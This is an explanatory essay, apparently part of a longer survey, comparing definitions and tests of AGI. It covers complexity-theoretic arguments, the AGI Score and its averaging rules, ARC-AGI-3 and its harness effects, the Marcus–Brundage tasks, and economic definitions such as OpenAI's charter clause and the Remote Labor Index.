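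A definition that lists the parts of a human mind could exclude intelligent machines that are built differently. Pothos and Widdows cite evidence that crows and their relatives solve problems about as well as chimpanzees, although bird and ape brains are laid out quite differently. Wang thinks that testing a robot's intelligence with human problems would be pointless if its senses and limbs were unlike ours. Requiring that robot to have the components of a human mind would be at least as unfair.

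Hussain and colleagues also criticise people who dismiss a language model as "just a machine" or "just a next-token predictor" (a token is a word or part of a word). These critics often don't say which capacity the machine lacks. If they define thinking as something only humans can do, their position is consistent, but no discovery about a machine could support or undermine it. "Next-token predictor" is also an outdated description, because developers now train models further on human ratings and on tasks with checkable answers. Critics who name a missing part, as LeCun does, avoid the first objection, because other people can look for the part and argue about whether it matters.

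A reasonable compromise is to require only the few features that any general intelligence would need, such as a way to remember what happened last month. But most of those features are abilities, which we can test for directly. Adding particular modules to the list would bring back the disagreements about the human mind.

### Whether learning from data can produce a human-like mind

Most developers now hope to reach AGI by training on data, without a blueprint of the mind. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) argues that no AI made this way in the next few decades will be anything like a human mind, and offers a mathematical proof.

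They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data about what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She wants a program, no longer than some limit, that behaves at least slightly like a person. With a non-negligible probability, she has to find a program A for which

Pr[A(s) is in B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation, B_s is the set of things a person might do in it, and B is the set of all possible behaviours. If people might do 10 things out of a possible 1,000, a program that acts at random succeeds 1% of the time, and Dr. Ingenia's program only has to do a little better. The required margin, ε(n), may shrink, but not too quickly, as n, the length of the situation's description, increases.

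Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that even this is intractable, which means that the resources needed grow faster than any fixed power of n. For comparison, when n is 100, n² is 10,000, but 2ⁿ is about 10^30. Their proof works by contradiction:

1. There is a puzzle in which you see examples of inputs, each with a yes-or-no answer. Either some short program gets every answer right, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. You have to say which.
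2. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara has shown that this puzzle is intractable.
3. Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. We could give it the puzzle's examples and test the program it produced on new ones. If the program beat guessing, a perfect program would have to exist. If repeated attempts all failed, there would almost certainly be none.
4. The method would then solve an intractable puzzle quickly, which is impossible. So Dr. Ingenia can't have such a method.

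They call existing systems "decoys", which seem human only until someone tests them rigorously. They also don't think it would help to build the mind one capacity at a time, because engineers who could quickly make all the pieces and put them together would have a quick way to make the whole.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a serious gap in the argument. Step 3 gives the learning method examples from the puzzle, which can follow almost any pattern, even one as scrambled as a secret code. Dr. Ingenia's method only has to work on human behaviour, which is highly structured. Chess players, for instance, nearly always follow the rules. A method could learn from human behaviour and still fail on the puzzle, so no contradiction arises.

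Computers can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones, but the same proof would show that they can't, because nothing in it depends on the data being about people. Guerzhoy adds that successful learning methods have built-in tendencies that suit their data. One kind of neural network learns easily from photographs because its structure suits natural images. Human behaviour might suit some learning method equally well, even if no method can learn every possible pattern.

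Van Rooij and colleagues think existing AI fails even their very low standard. That is hard to believe for typed conversation. Nearly every random string of letters is gibberish, so a program that usually gives replies a person might give is already far above chance. They could answer that their theorem is about what happens as situations become more complex, and a five-minute chat is simple. That is fair, but it means we can't predict from the theorem alone how far learning will get before it needs an unmanageable amount of resources.

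The gap in the proof doesn't mean that learning from data will succeed, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim that it will. To repair the argument, someone would have to show that human behaviour itself is too hard to learn. That would require an exact mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has.

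## Tests designed to replace human exams

Human exams leave out skills that nearly every candidate has, but a machine may lack those skills. Some researchers have therefore replaced the exams with other tests of what machines can do, ranging from checklists of mental abilities to computer games without instructions.

### The AGI Score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a "well-educated adult". Its test is based on a list of such an adult's mental abilities, adapted from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which is named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll.

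The theory arranges human abilities in three layers. General ability is at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing are in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities, such as learning to link two unrelated things, are at the bottom. Psychologists derived these layers from about a century of test results using factor analysis, a method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. Almost all major intelligence tests that psychologists give one-to-one now follow the theory, at least loosely.

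Critics such as Gary Canivez and Eric Youngstrom object that the broad abilities are hard to measure separately. In their view, a person's score for visual processing mostly reflects how well that person does on mental tests in general. This is a serious problem for a school psychologist trying to diagnose a child's particular weakness. It matters less for language models, which can be excellent at one broad ability and very bad at another.

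A more important problem for machines is that factor analysis finds only abilities on which people differ. If every adult could do something equally well, factor analysis would not detect it, and the theory would leave it out. Hendrycks and colleagues partly fill this gap with questions that almost anyone can answer, such as what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete.

Their test covers ten abilities, each worth 10 points, and 100 points means AGI.

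| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a probability problem about dice | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated rule for sorting cards | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Pick out the made-up words in a short list and put them in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
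| Long-term memory storage | Name a person you met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but none for storing new memories. The memory tasks test whether a model can recall details from earlier sessions, such as how the user's draft novel ended yesterday or which new format the company agreed on this week. GPT-5 also got none of the four points for avoiding invented facts. One question in that category is how Napoleon won his South African campaign, and the right answer is that he never fought one.

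Developers can hide such weaknesses. A model that can't form lasting memories can reread a very long record of the conversation, and a model that misremembers facts can look them up. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions". They think rereading takes a lot of computation and fails when a job requires days or weeks of accumulated experience. A search engine doesn't replace lasting memories of private conversations either.

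Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks but don't set fixed questions, so anyone can grade a model using the best tests available at the time. This makes the score harder to game, because there is no set exam for a developer to train a model on. But two graders may give the same model different scores, because a few points on one ability can depend on their judgement.

The project website of Hendrycks and colleagues lists scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, both of which OpenAI has since replaced. A current model would probably score well above 57. For example, GPT-5 didn't earn the point for inferring an unstated rule from feedback, but GPT-6 Astra did this very well in the games described below. Astra's score for memory storage is harder to guess, because those games don't test what a model remembers the next day.

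Full marks are also harder to get than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. Someone with a good degree may have forgotten calculus, draw badly and be unable to keep a beat. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100% represents a person who has mastered everything on the list, which takes much more than a college degree. Most well-educated adults would therefore score below the test's threshold for AGI.

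### How the averaging rule changes the result

Adding up the ten scores gives the same percentage as taking their arithmetic mean, so strengths can make up for weaknesses. The lawyer who can't form new memories could score 90% if everything else were perfect. Hendrycks and colleagues warn about this case and recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

The geometric mean is much less forgiving. To calculate it, we multiply the ten scores and take the tenth root. For GPT-5, this gives

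(9 × 10 × 10 × 7 × 4 × 0 × 4 × 4 × 6 × 3)^(1/10) = 0

The zero for memory storage cancels everything else. Now suppose that GPT-5 had earned a single point for memory storage. Its arithmetic mean would rise from 57% to 58%, but its geometric mean would become

(9 × 10 × 10 × 7 × 4 × 1 × 4 × 4 × 6 × 3)^(1/10) ≈ 4.9 out of 10, or 49%

The same small improvement raises the arithmetic mean by one percentage point and the geometric mean by 49. Even a tenth of a point for memory would lift the geometric mean to 39%. The geometric mean therefore reveals a missing ability that the arithmetic mean obscures, but it depends far too much on whether a grader gives a very weak performance zero or slightly more.

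Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, combines these rules in one formula:

AGI_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s_n^p) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s_n are the scores on n abilities, and p controls how much a strength can make up for a weakness. When p is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is stricter still. As p falls further, the result approaches the lowest score. A system that scores 90% on one ability and 10% on another gets 50% from the arithmetic mean, 30% from the geometric mean and 18% from the harmonic mean.

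Fourati's proposed measure averages AGI_p over every value of p from −1 to 1, so a system needs fairly even abilities to score well. Fourati calls this evenness coherence.

| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| Halfway to the geometric mean (p = 0.5) | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Fourati's average over all p from −1 to 1 | 7% | 24% |

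Fourati uses a total of 58% for GPT-5, one point above Hendrycks and colleagues' figure. The geometric mean is 16% instead of 0 because Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number to keep the formula from breaking down. If that number were a thousand times smaller, the geometric mean would fall to about 8%.

The range of p is also a choice. Averaging only from 0 to 1 would give GPT-5 about 45% instead of 24%. Fourati defends the 24% by pointing out that versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of hard visual puzzles. This is weak support, because a percentage of puzzles solved and an average of ten abilities are on different scales. Including harder puzzles would have lowered the ARC-AGI-2 scores.

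Under all these rules, a system must score 100% on every ability to get 100% overall, provided no ability can score above 100%. If AGI requires a perfect score, the choice of rule therefore can't change which systems qualify. The choice matters a great deal if the threshold is 90%, because a system with no lasting memory could then qualify under the arithmetic mean while scoring zero under the geometric mean.

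The rule also changes how far away AGI seems. GPT-5 came out about 29 months after GPT-4. If each measure kept rising at the rate it did between those two models, the total score would reach 100% in early 2029 and Fourati's measure in about 2036. Two models are far too few for a real forecast, but the seven-year gap comes entirely from how the scores are calculated, since both projections use the same two models.

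### DeepMind's ten faculties

Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult as their standard, but their scores don't come from testing a sample of such adults. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind think existing tests are weak because they lack solid human comparisons and leave out parts of human cognition.

Their own list has ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing about and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions (such as planning and holding back an impulse). The other two faculties, problem solving and social cognition, require several building blocks at once.

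Memory includes remembering to do something later, such as buying milk when you get to the shop, and forgetting information that is wrong or out of date.

Burnell and colleagues propose testing a system in three stages:

1. **Test the system.** Give it many tasks for each faculty, in different formats and at different levels of difficulty. The tasks should be secret, to prevent contamination, and an independent group should check both the tasks and the results.
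2. **Test people.** Give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. The sample should represent the population in age, sex and so on.
3. **Draw up a profile.** For each faculty, work out what percentage of the people the system outperforms.

A profile with ten percentages, one for each faculty, shows weaknesses that an average could hide. Burnell and colleagues conclude that a system that falls behind people on even one faculty can't match the generality of human intelligence, however well it does on the other nine.

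This standard is stricter than it sounds. They describe a system that falls below the human median on even one faculty as having significant weaknesses. If scores follow the usual bell curve and any two faculties correlate at 0.5, about the figure for human mental tests, only one person in 11 would be above the median on all ten faculties. The other ten people would have a "significant weakness", although they have general intelligence if anyone does.

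So a system could be as capable as a typical person and still score below the median on some tests. A fairer comparison might count the people whose lowest score is at least as high as the system's. This would allow the system to be as uneven as people are, but not more uneven.

Burnell and colleagues would also want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions about a system at the 99th percentile on every faculty. Such a system would match almost anyone in the sample, but no practical sample contains the full range of human ability. In a sample of 1,000 people, only ten make up the top 1%, and there may be no composer or surgeon among them. The tasks may also fail to isolate the faculty they are supposed to measure, and a model can give very different answers when it repeats the same task.

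Burnell and colleagues use a behavioural definition, so a system can take the same test whether or not it has a separate memory module. For example, an assistant might write everything it learns into a file and search the file whenever a user mentions last month's meeting. If it always finds the right note, it remembers the meeting by this definition. Hendrycks and colleagues might call it another workaround, since they don't accept search as a substitute for integrated memory.

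If the notes work as well as human memory, a behavioural definition probably should not count them as a failure. But the test has to check for more than recall on request. Someone who remembers a meeting can also notice, without a reminder, that today's plan contradicts what a colleague said there. An assistant that searches its notes only when asked would miss the contradiction.

Burnell and colleagues want to test the whole system that people use, including its built-in tools. They admit that this is a bit like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. And if a system can search the internet during a history test, its score is weak evidence of how much it remembers. They would at least give the human participants the same tools.

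The DeepMind paper contains no scores for real systems, only three imaginary profiles. Good tests don't yet exist for several faculties. In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, where they saw the largest gaps. Their framework's definition specifies more clearly than the AGI Score which people a machine is compared with, but it can't yet be used to measure how close any machine is to AGI.

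### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg, one of the DeepMind authors, had earlier tried to define intelligence without mentioning people at all. In 2007 he and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described it as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The terms have the following meanings:

- **π** (pi) is the agent, which could be a person, a program or a robot.
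- **μ** (mu) is an environment, such as a game of chess or a maze. It responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards.
- **Σ** (sigma) means that we add up the results for every environment that a computer could simulate.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- **K(μ)** is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that could simulate it.
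- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight that the environment gets. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- **Υ** (upsilon) is the agent's intelligence.

Nobody tells the agent how an environment works, so it has to learn from the results of its actions. An agent that learns quickly collects more reward because it spends less time making mistakes. This makes the formula an early definition based on learning, although it measures reward rather than learning speed directly.

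The weights have a strange effect. Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits, and so weights of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. A specialist gets 0.9 in the simplest and nothing in the other two. A generalist gets 0.5 in all three. Their scores are

specialist: 0.9 × 1/4 = 0.225

generalist: 0.5 × (1/4 + 1/8 + 1/32) ≈ 0.203

The specialist scores higher, although "general" intelligence is supposed to mean range. Real environments are far more complex than these, so running a mine or treating a patient would add almost nothing to the total. The formula still rewards range, because no agent can get a high score from one environment alone.

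Nobody can calculate the score exactly, either, because no method can find the shortest program for every environment. The program's length also depends on the programming language. José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe have proposed a practical, related test, the Anytime Universal Intelligence Test, which generates interactive environments automatically. According to AGI Society, it can accommodate agents that work at very different speeds.

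The formula ranks agents but has no threshold for AGI, so even a perfect calculation wouldn't tell us whether a machine qualifies. We would also have to calculate a human's score and decide how close to it the machine has to come.

### Chollet's definition

In a 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet argued that a high level of skill isn't evidence of intelligence unless we also know how the system acquired it. A developer can make a system good at chess by programming in extensive knowledge or letting it play millions of games. Under the 2007 formula, such a system scores the same as one that became equally good after ten games.

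Chollet instead defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills. If two systems become equally good at a new task, the one that started with less relevant knowledge and needed less experience is more intelligent. A task also counts for more if it differs a lot from what the system has seen before.

Chen and colleagues thought it didn't matter whether someone took one year or ten to master chess, but under Chollet's definition the faster learner is more intelligent. A language model's bar exam result is also weak evidence of how intelligent it is under this definition, because the model may have read more law than any person could in a lifetime.

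The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, defines AGI as the ability "to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". The foundation designs its puzzles and games to give people and machines an equal start. According to its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the tests require only knowledge that everyone has, for example that objects persist, things fall and some things pursue goals. They contain no words or numbers, and no conventions such as green for "go".

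Developers still found a way to prepare their models, which can generate huge numbers of similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and then train on their own reasoning. The foundation suspects that this happened, deliberately or not, with its first two sets of puzzles. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 used the correct number codes for green (3) and magenta (6), though its instructions hadn't mentioned them.

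### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 games, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can take a few actions, such as pressing one of five keys or clicking on a square. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. Each game has at least six levels, and the first is easy enough to teach the player the basics.

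To guard against luck, the designers aimed for games in which a program pressing keys at random for a million moves would not beat any level after the first. To guard against repetition, they tried writing one program that could solve two different games. They considered the games too similar if that program was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each level, the baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A system gets 100% if it completes every level of every game without exceeding the baseline for any level. A system that tries actions at random therefore scores poorly even if it eventually succeeds.

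The human baseline is higher than the average person's performance. It is the median number of actions among people who completed a level, so it leaves out those who failed, and half of those who succeeded needed more actions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48%. The designers' claim that people can solve every game is true, but it doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all.

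The test also measures only part of Chollet's idea. It counts actions in the game but doesn't measure what a model learned in training, how long it reasons or how much it costs to run. Running GPT-6 Astra with the settings that scored 99.9% cost ARC Prize $18,817, or $139 per game even if spread over all 135 games. Human testers got about $13 for each game they tried and $5 more for each one they completed.

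### Why GPT-6 Astra got two different scores

A language model needs a program called a harness to play these games. The harness shows it the grid, passes on its chosen action and controls what it can see on the next turn. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The model scored 62.7% with the standard one, which works the same way for every company's models and lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. It scored 99.9% with the other, called the provider adapter, which also preserves the model's private reasoning between turns and condenses long histories.

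OpenAI had found the same problem in July 2026 with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness threw away the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again on every turn. It could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but the harness deleted the oldest ones once the record passed 175,000 characters.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, went further. Their harness, Schema, has a model write down the rules of a game as a computer program, check the program against what happens and use it to plan. They reran games in which the model did badly at a higher reasoning setting, and kept the better score. On the public set of games, GPT-5.6 Sol's results were as follows:

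| Harness | GPT-5.6 Sol's score |
|---|---|
| Official harness | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's harness, which keeps reasoning and condenses history | 38.3% |
| Schema | 95.35% |

The model is the same in every row. Anyone who had read only the first score would have badly underestimated what it could do.

GPT-6 Astra's other results also suggest that lost memory explains most of its gap. With the standard harness, its score on the games varied between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on its reasoning setting. With the provider adapter, which let it keep what it had already worked out, it never scored below 96.7%, even with reasoning set to "none".

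Which score to use depends on the question. The standard harness is good for comparing companies, because none of them gets special treatment. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to succeed with it. For comparing GPT-6 Astra with people, 99.9% is the better figure. The human testers could remember their thoughts from one move to the next, and would surely have done much worse if they had forgotten them each time. OpenAI also uses the same two settings in its own products.

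In a third experiment, the model and the human testers worked under less comparable conditions. ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra write and run code, and in a maze game the model built separate programs for finding its way, fighting guards and predicting patrols. The human testers had no such tools, or even a scratch pad.

### What a full score establishes

When the foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best models scored below 1%. GPT-6 Astra scored nearly 100% in September, and in November TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to score 100%. Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that it used a provider adapter. On the older ARC-AGI-2, the winning score in the foundation's annual contest rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026.

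GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used about half as many actions as people on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to need far more actions than people even when it solved a game. The model described the games in a compact notation of its own, recording where things were, how they interacted and which moves to make next. This is good evidence against the view that such models can only repeat what they learned in training.

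ARC Prize still doesn't consider GPT-6 Astra to be AGI, and had warned at the launch that a full score would not prove that a system was. The games are small, their rules never change and each has a definite goal. By contrast, a person who takes over a failing school has to decide what counts as success, deal with people who disagree, and wait years to find out what worked. The foundation's definition of AGI requires a system to be able to learn any skill that a person can learn, and no set of short games could show that it can.

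The test is more informative when a machine fails. If ordinary people can quickly learn a game and a machine can't, despite having the same information and a working memory, the machine doesn't yet learn as people do. If the machine succeeds, the designers have to look for something else that is easy for people and hard for machines. The foundation describes the remaining gap as "definitionally a moving target" and is already planning harder tests, including tests of open-ended innovation.

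Changing the target isn't arbitrary here, because the definition always covered more than the games, though it looks unfair to a company that has just reached the old target. The weakness of this approach is that it has no final test. If designers keep failing to find anything that people learn more efficiently than AI does, that would be strong evidence of AGI, but someone would still have to decide when they had searched long enough.

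### The Marcus and Brundage tasks

In late 2024 Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, made a bet about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. They chose ten tasks:

1. Watch a new film and explain its plot and the characters' motives without making anything up.
2. Do the same for a new novel.
3. Write engaging short biographies without false claims.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
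5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize.
8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar.
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.
10. Turn mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

The threshold is eight of the ten tasks. AGI Society describes reaching it as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. The tasks suit this purpose better than exams because they are closer to finished work. The fifth task, for example, requires that the machine not invent court cases, which a bar exam can't test.

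On the day GPT-6 Astra came out, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten. He was impressed by the model's results on ARC-AGI-3 but thought the key question was how robust its abilities would be in open-ended, real tasks.

A count of zero now looks too low, or at least out of date. GPT-6 Astra learned dozens of unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a commercial game released after the model's training data ended. These results are strong evidence that models can do the fourth task, although "almost any new video game" also includes games that demand quick reactions. For the tenth task, AGI Society reports that OpenAI used GPT-6 Astra to formalise and verify another model's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question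 about the equations of fluid flow. A judge could reasonably want to see the same for many proofs by human mathematicians.

Other tasks will be harder to judge. There is no exact standard for a Pulitzer-worthy book, and two honest judges might disagree about the same one. As with Huang's list of tests, a single system would have to do all eight tasks to provide much evidence of generality.

The threshold is also far above the level of an ordinary person. Three of the ten tasks require work worthy of a major prize, so AI can't reach eight without completing at least one of them. Hardly anyone could do even one of these, let alone seven other tasks as well. A machine could match the breadth and level of human thinking and still fall short of the bet's threshold. If a single system completed eight tasks, it would be hard to deny that its intelligence was general.

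## Economic definitions and the declarations of company leaders

The tasks in Marcus and Brundage's bet are closer to real work than an exam is, but nobody has to pay for the results. Economic definitions of AGI are based on work that people pay for, or on the money a machine could make. Company leaders have sometimes used such definitions when declaring AGI near or achieved, and sometimes used no definition.

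### From jobs to pay

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", which AI programs would pass if they could do the jobs that people ordinarily do. The Foresight Institute quotes his suggestion that researchers measure progress by the fraction of jobs machines can do. Nilsson then relaxed the test so that machines only had to be able to do a job, whether or not they had replaced anyone. His reason, quoted in MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013), was that many of today's jobs will disappear anyway, just as making buggy whips did.

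MIRI, a research institute, suggested making the employment test concrete with a list of economically important jobs and a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving tests for a commercial driver's licence. But this turns the employment test back into a set of exams, and a machine could pass a licensing exam and still be bad at the job. MIRI also conceded that the test is a bit unfair, because probably no single person could pass all the exams.

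Under the definition in OpenAI's charter, AGI must outperform people at "most economically valuable work". The charter also promises that if a safety-conscious rival comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing and help. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival succeeds within two years.

The word "most" could be measured in several ways, such as by number of jobs or by total pay. Suppose an economy consists of six cleaners who earn $40,000 a year each and four lawyers who earn $100,000 each. A machine that outperforms the lawyers but can't clean can do 40% of the jobs but 62.5% of the work as measured by pay, so it is AGI only by the second measure. Now suppose the machine lowers the price of legal work to a tenth of what it was. Legal work is then worth only 14% of the total, so the machine is no longer AGI by either measure, even though it can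 do the same work as before.

Forecasters can avoid this problem by fixing the year whose economic roles they count. For example, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) cites a threshold of being able to automate more than 90% of the economic roles that existed in 2025.

Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI governance at the University of Sydney, questions why economic value should define general intelligence. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), she points out that economic value depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, and that the charter's definition favours productivity over care and ethical judgement. Bringing up a child at home, for example, takes much general intelligence but is unpaid. Aguilera Briones adds that a machine can displace workers because it is cheap, even if it does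 not match their mental abilities. Ticket barriers replaced ticket collectors in this way.

The best defence of economic definitions is that people care about AGI largely because of how it would affect their work. Such definitions are therefore useful for forecasting job losses, but they are a poor guide to whether a machine can think as broadly as a person.

### The AGI clause in Microsoft's contract

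For several years, a lot of money depended on what counted as AGI. When Microsoft first invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, the deal included a clause giving it preferred access to technology developed before AGI, but not to AGI itself. OpenAI's non-profit board would reportedly decide when the company had reached AGI (Kahn). Huxiu's Chinese commentary *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) describes the clause as insurance for OpenAI's promise that AGI would benefit all of humanity. In its account, investors could profit from earlier systems, but AGI would be too important for one company to own.

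The charter's definition is too vague for a contract. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, by the software developer Willison (2026), quotes a December 2024 report by The Information about a more exact definition. According to the report, under an undisclosed 2023 agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

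A profit threshold is easier to check, but it has little to do with intelligence. A company might make $100 billion from a narrow system that chooses which adverts to show, while a system as capable as any person might make very little if several rivals sold one just as good. Someone would also have to judge how much a system could earn before it had earned it. OpenAI was far from the threshold. Kahn wrote in March 2026 that the company had reportedly taken in $13 billion the year before, burned through $8 billion in cash, and did not expect to break even until 2030.

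Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would declare AGI too early, according to Fortune (2025). Under an agreement that Microsoft (2025) announced that month, an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even if AGI came first. But its exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue would last only until AGI. It would lose access to OpenAI's confidential research methods when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. The announcement didn't name the panel's members or give a definition for them to apply.

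On 27 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said jointly that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether it had been reached had not changed. On 27 April they replaced the arrangement. Under the terms Microsoft (2026) published, its licence still runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will make payments until 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI, and Willison concludes that the AGI clause is no longer in force.

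### The Remote Labor Index

Applying the charter's definition requires evidence of how well AI does paid work. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects, most of them from professionals on freelance platforms. Each project includes the brief, the necessary files and the professional's finished work. In one, the client wants a one-minute animated advert for a tree-care company and supplies only a recorded voiceover. Half of the projects took the professional more than 11.5 hours, and a few took over 100. The median price was $200.

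An AI agent gets the same brief and files. Three human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the percentage of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good as the professional's. The researchers keep 230 of the projects private to prevent contamination.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5% and earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the tested agents' work, missing parts in 36% and corrupted or unusable files in 18%. Failures included a video that lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. The few successes included sound effects for a retro video game, logos and written reports.

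The rate has since risen quickly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

| Date | Best system | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Some of this rise comes from better working conditions. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) report that the first agents had only an hour per project and lacked much of the relevant software. By July, agents had up to 24 hours, over 30 professional applications and a second AI agent that criticised their work until it approved the work or the budget ran out. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% even though it already had much more time and software than the first agents, so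 better models are probably the main reason for the rise.

A rate of 41.3% doesn't mean that AI can do 41.3% of remote work. The index covers 23 of the 64 categories on Upwork, a large freelance platform, and leaves out jobs that involve talking to the client or working in a team, such as tutoring and project management. Brand and Burnham add that the projects come with complete instructions, which office workers rarely get. They think that even AI with very high scores would change jobs more than replace them, because people would spend more time delegating work to AI and checking it.

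The index is also much harder than matching one person would be, because it compares the AI with a different specialist on each project. Hardly anyone can draw floor plans, arrange music and design jewellery to a professional standard, so a typical adult would probably score far below 41.3%. But the charter's definition requires AI to outperform people at most valuable work, and Claude Fable 5.2 fell short of the professionals on more than half of these projects. On this evidence, it doesn't yet meet that definition.

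### Why exam results and work results diverge

Anthropic's November 2026 comparison includes both the Remote Labor Index and Humanity's Last Exam.

| Model | Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.2% | 20.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.6% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.7% | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 74.2% | 41.3% |

Between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, the exam score rose by about 9 points while the work score more than doubled. One likely reason is that an exam gives marks for each correct answer, whereas a client may reject a whole project because of one bad mistake. Suppose a project has 20 parts that must all be right, and an AI has the same independent probability of getting each part right.

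| Chance of getting each part right | Average mark on a 20-question exam | Chance that the whole project is right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 0.90^20 ≈ 12% |
| 95% | 95% | 0.95^20 ≈ 36% |
| 98% | 98% | 0.98^20 ≈ 67% |

The example shows how a small improvement on an exam can accompany a large improvement at work, although real clients forgive small faults and real mistakes aren't independent.

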